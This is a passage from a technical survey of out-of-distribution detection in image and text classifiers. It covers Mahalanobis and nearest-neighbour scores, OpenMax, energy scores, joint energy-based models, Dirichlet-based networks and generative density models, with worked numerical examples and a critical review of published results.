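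The measured gains are uneven. Across the 44 networks, the relative distance lowered the average FPR@95 only from 42.5% to 41.8%. On NINCO alone the gain was larger, about 4.6 points. That fits the relative distance's original purpose of detecting near anomalies, if NINCO's images count as near. Li and colleagues found that it helped ResNets detect ImageNet-OOD images but made little difference to transformers or made them worse. In the other comparison it made an ordinary ResNet-50 much worse, so the kind of network isn't a reliable guide to whether it helps.

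*MahaVar* (2026) uses another quantity from the same Gaussians, the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. In a network with tight, evenly spaced clusters, a normal image is close to one mean and far from the others, so its distances vary a lot. An anomaly in the middle of the clusters is about equally far from every mean, so its distances vary little.

### Nearest neighbours in place of a Gaussian

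A detector can also work without fitting a distribution to the features. It stores the features of the training images, usually normalised to the same length, and scores a new input by the distance from its features to their k-th nearest neighbour in the stored set.

This works for classes that a Gaussian describes badly. Return to the class whose first feature is near 3 and whose second is near either 8 or −8. A Gaussian fitted to it has its mean at (3, 0), in the empty space between the two clusters, and therefore rates (3, 0) as the most typical input. A nearest-neighbour detector flags (3, 0) because no training example is close to it. (In this toy case the features have to keep their original lengths.)

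Storing and searching the training features takes more memory and time than using a fitted Gaussian. Storing 1,024 features for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes about 5 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, while the Gaussian's class means and covariance take about 8 megabytes.

Despite their flexibility, nearest neighbours did worse on average than the plain Mahalanobis distance in Müller and Hein's comparison (48.9% against 42.5%), and worse than Mahalanobis++ on every one of the 44 networks. They were more dependable in the worst case, though. On the ResNet-50 with contrastive training, they missed 47.0% of the anomalies, while the Gaussian missed 95.5%. A plausible reason for their weak average is that they weight every direction equally, so the directions with the most spread dominate the distance. Müller and Hein invented one of the competing methods, but their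 comparison covers many public networks and includes the cases in which their own method lost.

### Networks that preserve distances

All these scores use the network's features without changing how the network learns them. Two other methods, spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), change the training so that different inputs are less likely to have the same features.

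Both use spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of a layer whenever the layer could stretch the difference between two inputs by more than a set factor. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches differences by at most a factor c below 1, then for any two inputs

(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖[x + g(x)] − [x′ + g(x′)]‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit matters for anomalies, because it prevents the block from moving two different inputs onto the same point.

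SNGP then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose predictions become less certain as the features move away from those of the training data, as in a radial basis function network. DDU keeps the softmax layer and fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to the features of each class. It uses the density of the features to detect unusual inputs and the entropy of the class probabilities to detect ambiguous ones.

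The guarantee on distances weakens with each added block. With c = 0.5, one block preserves at least half of any distance, but ten in a row are only guaranteed to preserve about a thousandth. Networks also reduce the dimension of their inputs, and any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must give some different images the same features. Even where a network preserves distances, they are distances between pixel values, which can be large for two photographs of the same dog if one is slightly shifted.

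The regularised features helped in DDU's own experiment. But according to Müller and Hein, detectors with a full Gaussian mixture have worked only in small-scale settings with this kind of special training, and have so far failed on ready-made ImageNet-scale networks. Many users therefore cannot use them, because they start from a large pretrained network and cannot retrain it.

### The directions that matter depend on the anomaly

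Li and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance works much better when it uses the right directions in feature space, but that the right directions differ from one set of anomalies to another. A calculation shows how the features can contain so much information and still be of little use.

Suppose there are 512 independent Gaussian features, and an anomaly differs from a class in just one of them, by 5 standard deviations. This difference adds 25 to the expected squared distance. But the squared distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 32, so variation in the other 511 features mostly hides the difference.

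| Features that the distance uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | about 0.70 |
| 32, including the relevant one | about 0.95 |
| Only the relevant one | above 0.999 |
| Any number, without the relevant one | 0.50 |

A detector that keeps the wrong 32 features is worse than one that keeps them all. Without knowing the anomalies, one can only guess from the normal data which directions will matter. *ReMaD* (2026) drops the directions in which the training features vary least, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. This is sensible if those directions contain only noise, but a feature that hardly varies among normal images could also be the one that reveals an anomaly. For example, if the normal images are all of cats, a feature that detects wheels would hardly vary, yet it could reveal a picture of a car.

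Li and colleagues divided the detector's total error into error from irrelevant directions, error from features that don't distinguish the anomalies, and a remainder. Irrelevant directions accounted for a significant share of the error for textures and for iNaturalist's plants and animals. Larger networks did not remove the problem. Even with the largest of the 12 networks they compared by size, the best practical score performed worse than the Mahalanobis distance with well-chosen directions.

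### A better fit can detect less

A Gaussian model that fits the normal features less accurately can be better at detecting anomalies. Li and colleagues found this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They started with the standard model, one Gaussian per class with the estimated covariance, and replaced the covariance step by step with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Each step worsened the fit to normal features but improved the detection of ImageNet-OOD images.

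They explain how this can happen with a single feature. Normal inputs follow N(0, 1) and anomalies follow N(2, 1). A detector that models the normal inputs correctly scores each input by its squared distance from 0. Its AUROC is only about 0.86 because it also flags normal inputs on the left, where there are few anomalies. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, the model describes normal inputs very poorly, but larger values now always get higher anomaly scores, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92, the best any detector can achieve. The same change would have ruined the detector if the anomalies had been on the left.

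The covariance experiment covers one network and one set of anomalies, so it doesn't show that the identity matrix is better in general. But Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the Euclidean distance for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and anomalies from TinyImageNet. Which distance works better presumably depends on whether the anomalies differ from normal data in directions where normal features vary a lot or a little.

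Detection can be easier when a network's features are closer to Gaussian, even though fitting a given set of features more closely does not make it easier. In Müller and Hein's results, the networks whose features were closest to Gaussian were among the best at detecting anomalies with the plain distance. This also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but Li and colleagues compared different models of the same features, whereas Müller and Hein compared different features.

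### Is the score a probability?

Under the Gaussian model, each Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density and a tail probability. In the example, the input at (3, 8) had a tail probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. That figure assumes that the features still follow a Gaussian eight standard deviations out, where there are no training data to check it. Real features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so distances that are nearly impossible under the model can occur regularly among normal images.

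A simple way to get a valid tail probability is to count the held-out normal images that are further away than the new input. This works even if the Gaussian is wrong, as long as the held-out images come from the same source as future normal inputs. However, the number of held-out images limits how small a probability the data can support. If none of 10,000 held-out images is further away, the data support the claim that the tail probability is below about 0.03%, but not that it is close to 10⁻¹⁴.

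Even a correct tail probability differs from the probability that the input is an anomaly, which also depends on how common anomalies are and how they are distributed in feature space. Inputs at (3, 8), (3, −8) and (11, 0) all have a squared distance of 64, although they could have three quite different causes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis scores separated most anomalies from normal images, but the scores of different kinds of anomaly overlapped heavily, so they were a poor guide to which kind an input was.

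A detector that matches the average for Mahalanobis++ flags 5% of normal images and about 65% of anomalies. If 1 image in 100 is an anomaly, then out of 10,000 images it flags about 65 of the 100 anomalies and 495 of the 9,900 normal images. A flagged image therefore has only about a 12% chance of being an anomaly, even if its tail probability under the Gaussian is very small.

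## Can the output scores themselves be given a distribution?

One can fit a distribution to a classifier's logits, or treat the logits as already defining one. But training on labels determines only the differences between the logits, and most of these methods also depend on their overall level.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) replaces softmax with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class and uses the pattern of all the logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, so an image that raises only the hammerhead logit is suspicious.

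OpenMax needs no retraining. The preparation uses the training images that the network labels correctly:

1. Average the logit vectors of each class. Bendale and Boult call the result the mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each image's logits lie from the mean of its class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class.

For a new input, OpenMax then adjusts the logits:

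1. Take the ten classes with the highest logits and compute the distance d from each class's mean.
2. Multiply the logit of the class ranked i by 1 − F(d) · (10 − i)/10, where F is the cumulative Weibull probability for that class.
3. Add up everything removed from the logits and use the sum as the logit for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

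The Weibull probability is zero up to a distance τ, and beyond it

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where λ sets the width of the tail and κ its shape. The paper's pseudocode prints only the exponential term, which would penalise inputs close to the mean, but its text specifies the cumulative probability.

### Why a Weibull distribution?

Extreme value theory describes the largest or smallest of many random values, much as the central limit theorem describes their sum. If n distances are independent and each is below x with probability G(x), the largest is below x with probability G(x)ⁿ. Suppose that no distance can exceed a limit b, and that near b the chance of exceeding x shrinks like c(b − x)^κ. For large n,

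G(x)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc(b − x)^κ)

so the gap between the largest distance and the limit follows a Weibull distribution. The shape of G away from the limit no longer matters. If the distances have no upper limit, the maximum can follow one of two other distributions, the Gumbel or the Fréchet.

The theory is a good reason to model the extremes separately, because the typical distances in a class are a poor guide to its edge. But it does not lead exactly to OpenMax. The derivation gives a Weibull distribution for the gap below the limit, while OpenMax fits one to the distances themselves, and the 20 largest distances in one sample are not 20 independent maxima. Bendale and Boult cite earlier work that found Weibull tails in the scores of recognition systems, so their choice rests on empirical results as well as theory.

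### An example with three classes

Suppose a network classifies dogs, wolves and trucks. Dogs look like wolves, so the mean logits for dogs are (10, 6, 0). Let the Weibull distribution for dogs have τ = 3, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2.

A fooling image has logits (10, 0, 0). Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.99%, higher than the 98.2% for an image exactly at the mean. But the fooling image is 6 units from the mean, so F(6) = 1 − e^(−4) ≈ 0.98. If OpenMax revises the top three classes, it can remove up to two-thirds of the highest-ranked class's logit. Here it moves 6.54 from "dog" to "unknown", which leaves "dog" with 3.46. The other logits stay at zero. The probabilities are then 95% for "unknown" and 4% for "dog".

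An ordinary dog with logits (9, 5, 0) is 1.4 units from the mean, so OpenMax leaves its dog logit unchanged and still labels it a dog. A fox with logits (9, 6, 0) is even closer, so OpenMax accepts it as a dog too.

### Results on ImageNet and fooling images

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 came from classes in an earlier edition of ImageNet that the network had never seen, and 15,000 were fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best confidence threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Its gain over the network without any threshold was 12.3 points.

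OpenMax did particularly well on fooling images, because the search that produces them raises the score of one class without reproducing the usual scores of related classes. New classes that closely resembled known ones were harder, which is partly why Bendale and Boult kept the confidence threshold. OpenMax also rejected some normal photographs that showed two objects, such as one of an agama lizard and a jeep, but it accepted each of these two once the photograph was cropped.

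Fitting more than 20 distances caught more anomalies but also rejected more normal images. Bendale and Boult suggest tuning such settings on a sample of unknown images, so the method still relies on some assumptions about the anomalies.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits "open space risk", the risk of assigning known labels to inputs far from the training data. The proof uses distance between logits, so the guarantee doesn't cover an anomaly that has the same logits as an image of a dog.

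### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a simpler score, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Here f_k(x) is the logit of class k, and high energy suggests an anomaly. The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the largest logit plus the energy. Normal images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so the two partly cancel. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

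The table shows averages over six sets of anomalies for a network called WideResNet.

| Training images | Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 0.909 | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 0.919 | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.933 | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 0.755 | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 0.796 | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 0.841 | 54.0% |

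Energy beat softmax confidence on both measures, though on CIFAR-10 most of the gain was in FPR@95. On textures, its AUROC was lower (0.852 against 0.885 for confidence). Energy had no settings to tune, unlike the Mahalanobis distance in this comparison. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes energy's wide use to this kind of simplicity.

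Liu and colleagues also claim that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Any positive density can be written as exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. If the classifier's energy is the E in this formula, then low energy means high density, but that depends on whether training makes the two match.

### One classifier, many energies

Ordinary training does not make a classifier's output scores define a distribution over inputs. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit lowers the energy by c(x) but leaves the differences between the logits unchanged, so the class probabilities and the training loss stay the same. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) describes this as an extra degree of freedom hidden in the logits. With a suitable c(x), the energy could represent any positive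 density without changing the classifier.

The two bell curves with means −2 and 2 show how much this matters. A classifier is perfect as long as its second logit exceeds its first by 4x. The table shows minus the energy for three pairs of logits that meet this condition. The last pair consists of the logarithms of p(x|y)p(y), so it gives the true log density.

| Input x | Logits 0 and 4x | Logits −2x and 2x | Log of p(x\|y)p(y) for each class |
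|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0 | 40.0 | −163.6 |
| −2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 40.0 | −163.6 |

With the first pair, x = 20 gets the most normal energy score, and the whole left-hand class looks suspicious. With the second pair, both extremes look normal. Only the last pair gives both extremes anomalous scores, and more labelled data would not lead ordinary training to favour it over the other two.

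OpenMax has a related problem. Subtracting 10 from every logit the network produces changes neither the class probabilities nor the distances between logit vectors. But the fooling image in the earlier example would then have a top logit of 0, so OpenMax would have nothing to remove and would label the image a dog with 96% probability.

### Why the energy score still works

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of normal inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. It also lowers the other logits, however. If gradient descent could adjust the logits directly, a small step of size η would add η(1 − p_y) to the correct logit and subtract ηp_k from each of the others. These changes sum to zero. Their effect on the energy is approximately

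ΔE ≈ −η(p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

The term in brackets is never negative when the correct class is already the most probable. If the network gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, the energy falls by 0.08η when the first label is correct and rises by 0.72η when the second is. So energy tends to fall on training images that the network labels correctly. But this is a by-product of how training proceeds, and it doesn't make energy a measure of how common an input is.

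The changes to the output weights also sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the class weights, so for any given features the average logit stays at the value set by the initial random weights. If this average is close to zero, energy depends only on the gaps between logits, as confidence does. With two classes, it then ranks inputs exactly as confidence does. With more classes, the rankings can differ, and energy has the practical advantage of not leveling off as confidence approaches 100%.

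### Training the energy to be a density

Grathwohl and colleagues changed the training so that c(x) matters. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, uses a classifier's logits to define the density of an input and label together:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classifier objective, and the second equals −E(x) − log Z. Z sums exp(f_k(x)) over all classes and integrates it over all possible images, so raising the logits for one kind of image increases Z and lowers the density of every other kind. Adding the same constant to the energy of every image still doesn't affect the objective, but it doesn't change how the images rank. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best energy is minus the true log density, up to a constant.

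Nobody can compute Z for images, but training needs only its gradient:

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = −∂E(x)/∂θ + average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ

The average is over images x′ drawn from the model. Each update therefore lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of the model's samples. To draw a sample, the method starts from noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step.

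Each of these steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Grathwohl and colleagues also report that training regularly diverged and they had to restart it with different settings. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, attributes this instability to poor samples, which unbalance the two parts of the gradient, and proposes a way to rebalance them. *JEM++* (2021) also tries to improve the method's accuracy, stability and speed. Researchers still use these models, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

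On CIFAR-10 the JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same type. Grathwohl and colleagues had removed batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising training, which explains most of the difference, since the ordinary network reached only 93.6% without it.

The table shows AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The values come from Grathwohl and colleagues, except those for the energy of an ordinary classifier, which Liu and colleagues measured in a separate experiment.

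| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from Glow, a generative model | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient of the log density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

JEM's density score detected anomalies much better than Glow's, but JEM's softmax confidence and the energy of an ordinary classifier both did better still on all three sets. Training doesn't tie an ordinary classifier's energy to the density, which suggests that the energy score works for some reason other than density. However, a JEM only approximates the true density, so the comparison doesn't show how well the exact density would do.

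The gradient score flags inputs where the log density changes rapidly. Grathwohl and colleagues argue that an image with high density outside the typical set should be surrounded by much lower densities. This argument fails for the grey static discussed earlier. There the gradient's length is about 55 for ordinary samples and exactly zero for the plain grey image, so plain grey would score as the most normal image of all. The gradient score worked considerably better than density on real images, but the typicality argument can't fully explain why.

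### A distribution over class probabilities

A network can also output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a positive count α_k for each class. The average probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the total count, and a higher total makes the distribution narrower.

For a cat-and-dog network, counts of (100, 100) mean that the probability of "dog" is 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. This suits a blurred photograph that could show either animal. With counts of (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, which suits a photograph of an aeroplane. Softmax would give 50% in both cases. Ideally, the total count would be high for normal inputs, including ambiguous ones, and low for anomalies.

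Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed prior networks in 2018, which output such distributions. With the common choice α_k = exp(f_k(x)), the average probabilities are the ordinary softmax probabilities, and the total count is exp(−E(x)). The total is therefore the energy score in another form, and ordinary labels leave it undetermined for the same reason.

This also follows from the labels. The probability that a Dirichlet distribution assigns to one observed label is α_y/α₀, so counts of (9, 1) and (900, 100) fit that label equally well. Similarly, tossing each of many coins once lets us estimate their average chance of heads, but not how much that chance varies between coins.

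### What makes the total count fall?

In a prior network, the total count is lower for anomalies because training includes examples of them. The network is trained to give normal images a high total, concentrated on the correct class, and to give the sample anomalies a count of 1 for every class. This is a form of outlier exposure, so how well it works on other anomalies depends on what the network learns from the samples.

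Evidential learning tries to avoid the need for sample anomalies in training. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and adding 1 gives that class's count in the Dirichlet distribution. If an input provides no evidence, all counts are 1 and the distribution is flat. One common loss averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution and adds λ times a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution is from the flat one.

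The cross-entropy part favours high totals. If the correct class has an average probability of 90%, the loss is 0.111 for counts of (9, 1) and 0.106 for (90, 10). The penalty pulls the total down again. For an input x, the counts that minimise the combined loss are

α_k = 1 + p(k|x)/λ

so the total is K + 1/λ, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the best total is 110 for every normal input, whether the source produces it constantly or almost never. The density p(x) affects how often an input contributes to the loss, but not which counts are best for it. For an aeroplane, the loss specifies nothing at all.

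Other versions use squared error or penalise only the evidence for wrong classes. If they train only on labelled normal inputs, their losses don't specify the total evidence for anomalies either. This total may still fall in practice, because an anomaly that activates few familiar features could provide little evidence for any class, but that depends on how the network extrapolates.

### What logits look like in practice

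Raina and Schmah tested whether a Gaussian, an obvious candidate, fits the logits of their Bayesian network for handwritten digits, and their tests rejected it. They used 1,000 images per digit and sampled the weights 500 times for each image. For the logit of the correct class, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is 1 for perfectly Gaussian data, ranged from 0.983 for the digit 6 to 0.998 for the digit 0, and the test rejected a Gaussian for every digit. When images were tested individually, the correct logit passed in only 2 of 1,000 cases. Tests of all ten logits together also rejected a Gaussian.

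For single logits, these deviations are fairly small, but they are statistically clear because each test used 5,000 values, enough to detect slight differences. Much of the variation came from sampling the weights, so the tests are weaker evidence of how an ordinary classifier's logits vary from one image to another, which is what a method like OpenMax has to model.

The same experiments show that the largest logit can be unreliable. For an ordinary network trained on 1,000 digits, it had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the entropy of the class probabilities reached 0.73. Distance to nearby training images, measured over all ten logits, reached 0.85, which supports OpenMax's use of the whole logit vector. When Raina and Schmah averaged the Bayesian network's logits over the sampled weights, the largest logit reached 0.94. It also reached 0.91 for an ordinary pretrained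 network on CIFAR-10, so it does not always fail for ordinary networks.

### The largest logit and the others

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared the sorted logits of normal images and anomalies in CLIP, a network that matches images with written labels. The average logit was often similar for the two groups, but normal images had a higher top logit and lower other logits than anomalies, whose logits were closer together.

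The energy score uses only part of this pattern. Raising any logit lowers the energy, so high logits for the other classes make an input look more normal. For example, an image with one logit of 9 and nine of 8 has an energy of −10.5, while an image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 has an energy of −10.0. The first image therefore counts as more normal, although its softmax confidence is only 23%.

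Liang and colleagues proposed LogitGap, the average difference between the top logit and the others:

LogitGap(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (f_max(x) − f_k(x))

Adding c(x) to every logit doesn't change this score, so the score avoids the part of the logits that training leaves undetermined. It still measures only how clearly one known class stands out from the rest. Liang and colleagues report better detection than with existing scores, both for CLIP and for ordinary classifiers. In a refined version, they leave out the lowest logits, which overlap heavily between normal images and anomalies. They choose how many logits to keep using at most 100 normal images and artificial anomalies made by mixing and distorting their features.

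The theorem about LogitGap shows that it accepts no more anomalies than softmax confidence does, but only when the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, that threshold is nearly 2,000. Unless the logits are enormous, softmax confidence at such temperatures is almost a linear function of the same gap, so the two scores would behave almost identically.

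### Results on larger networks and on text

The choice of score also matters less on large datasets than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. In Li and colleagues' experiments on 14 ImageNet networks, the largest logit, the energy and the entropy all accepted more than 60% of anomalies on average, compared with 66.5% for softmax confidence.

The effect of using the largest logit depended on both the anomalies and the network. On ResNet-50, it reduced the share of textures accepted as normal from 66% to 54%, but raised the share for ImageNet-OOD from 77% to 80%. On the largest network, DINOv2, it reduced the share from 48% to 34% for textures and from 56% to 45% for ImageNet-OOD.

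Li and colleagues found even higher error rates on text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. The anomalies included sentence pairs based on image captions, and at least 95% of these pairs passed as normal under each of the four scores. But the same three labels apply to the caption pairs, so BART's confidence may often have been justified even though the text came from a different source.

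## Does modelling the inputs directly work better?

Training on labels does not determine p(x), so one remedy is to fit a second model to the inputs and flag any input with a low density. Engineers had some success with this in the early 1990s, using small numbers of carefully chosen measurements. Photographs proved much harder. In 2018, researchers found that leading generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

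### A density model beside the classifier

The idea goes back at least to 1993, when Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* described a fault monitor for the large antennas that track spacecraft for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Every four seconds, a small neural network used 12 features of the sensor readings to estimate the probabilities of normal operation and three common faults. But an antenna can fail in thousands of other ways. Each is too rare to model separately, yet one of them is quite likely to occur eventually, and the network would have to assign it to one of its four states.

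Smyth added a fifth state, "unknown", whose probability comes from Bayes' rule:

p(unknown | x) = p(x | unknown) p(unknown) / [p(x | unknown) p(unknown) + p(x | known) p(known)]

The classifier's probabilities then apply only to what is left:

p(state i | x) = p(state i | x, known) · [1 − p(unknown | x)]

Smyth modelled the density p(x | known) as a mixture of ten Gaussians. He fitted it to only two of the 12 features, the ones that seemed most sensitive to changes in the system, because estimating a density takes far more data as the number of dimensions grows. For p(x | unknown), he assumed that all values within fixed bounds were equally likely.

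In the example of the two bell curves at −2 and 2, suppose that 10% of inputs are unknown and spread evenly between −50 and 50.

| Input x | Right-hand class, classifier alone | Unknown | Right-hand class, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 5 | Practically 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 6 | Practically 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | Practically 0% |

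The combined model treats x = 0 as ambiguous and x = 20 as unfamiliar, but its probabilities in between depend on the bounds assumed for unknown inputs. If unknown inputs could lie anywhere between −5,000 and 5,000, their density would be a hundred times lower, and the probability of "unknown" at x = 6 would fall from 94% to 14%. Smyth called the need to specify this density the method's main weakness. Setting a threshold on p(x | known) instead would avoid having to specify it, but he pointed out that choosing a threshold is no easier.

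Smyth tested the monitor on a 34-metre antenna in California by introducing two known faults for 15 minutes each. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the first fault, the monitor reported an unknown state. The sensor data from those minutes contained large disturbances of unknown origin, although the report had first looked like a false alarm. The classifier without the density model also detected a problem then, but labelled it as one of the known faults. In further tests, he left known faults out of the classifier's training, and the monitor classified every one of them as unknown.

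A generative model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combination did, but it was significantly worse at telling the known states apart. That is a good argument for using both, although the evidence comes from a few demonstrations on one kind of machine and Smyth gave no error rates.

### Oil pipelines

Christopher Bishop used a density model to check a network's reliability in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). He applied it to monitoring pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the task as measuring the flow non-invasively.

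His argument, as Hodge and Austin (2004) explain in a survey of outlier detection, starts from the training error. For a network with output y(x) that minimises squared error, the part of the error that training can reduce is

∫ [y(x) − ⟨t|x⟩]² p(x) dx

where ⟨t|x⟩ is the average correct answer for input x. The factor p(x) means that mistakes matter only in proportion to how often the input occurs. If a region holds a millionth of the probability, being wrong by 1 throughout it adds only a millionth to the error, so training does little to correct the network there.

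Bishop estimated p(x) with Parzen windows, which place a small bump on every training example and average the bumps. Hodge and Austin report that he made confidence in the network's output proportional to the square root of this density. An input with a hundredth of another's density would get a tenth of its confidence. This matches the statistical rule that an average over a hundred times as many examples is typically ten times as accurate.

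This kind of score measures how well the training data support the network's answer. It flags rare normal inputs as well as anomalies, which is reasonable if the aim is to decide when to trust the network.

### A guarantee far from the data

In 2019, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein used a construction much like Smyth's to prove that a neural network becomes unsure far from its training data. They gave each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K for inputs from the other source. Let r(x) be the ratio

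r(x) = p(x | known) p(known) / [p(x | unknown) p(unknown)]

The combined probability of class y is then

p(y | x) = [r(x) p(y | x, known) + 1/K] / [r(x) + 1]

Since the classifier's own probability cannot exceed 1, confidence is at most (r + 1/K)/(r + 1). With ten classes and r = 0.01, this limit is 10.9%, whatever the neural network computes.

Meinke and Hein modelled both densities as mixtures of Gaussians and made the Gaussians for the other source wider. Far from the data, the density of the wider Gaussians shrinks more slowly, so r tends to zero and confidence tends to 1/K. Hein and colleagues had earlier described this kind of guarantee as an open problem for neural networks. Because a Gaussian depends only on distance from its centre, the same reasoning bounds confidence for every image within a given distance of a chosen one, including images that an adversary has altered.

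"Far" can be quite far, though. Take the grey static from earlier as the normal source and static with twice the contrast as an equally common alternative. The ratio is

r(x) = 2³⁰⁷² · exp(−3‖x‖²/8)

Normal samples lie at a distance of about 55 from plain grey, and r falls below 1 at about 75. At 76, a ten-class network's confidence is practically certain to be at its minimum of 10%. But at plain grey, r = 2³⁰⁷², so the bound on confidence is practically 100% and provides no guarantee. For anomalies that lie among the normal images, performance depends entirely on how good the densities are.

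### House numbers look more normal than frogs

Neither Smyth nor Bishop had to estimate a density for photographs, but by 2018 neural networks could do so. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these networks' density estimates would detect anomalies.

They concentrated on Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, which should follow a standard bell curve. The change-of-coordinates rule then gives the density of the image:

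log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|

The last term, the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, measures how much f expands volume around x. Computing it for an arbitrary network would be very slow, so Glow uses layers that make it easy. Such a layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. Two networks compute a scale s and a shift t from b, and the layer outputs exp(s) · a + t along with b unchanged. Because the output includes b, it is enough to recompute s and t and then recover a. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values in s.

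The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 1.262 |
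| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, by an average of 1.075 bits for each of the 3,072 values in an image. That is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. A detector that flags low-density images would therefore do worse than chance here, which is why Glow's density did so badly on house numbers in the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues.

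Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder, which describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables. A Glow trained on faces also gave house numbers a higher density than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a much higher density than ImageNet images, and CIFAR images a modestly higher one. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

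They first suspected the volume term. Images of house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on log p(f(x)), as hoped, but much higher on the volume term. But when they restricted Glow to transformations that expand volume equally everywhere, house numbers still received higher likelihoods. Stopping training early did not help either, because the reversal was present throughout training.

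For these restricted flows, they traced the gap to the location and variance of the two sets of images and to the curvature of the model's log density. The grey static shows how this can happen. If another source has the same centre but a variance of v per value instead of 1, its average log density under the original bell curve is higher by

d(1 − v)/2

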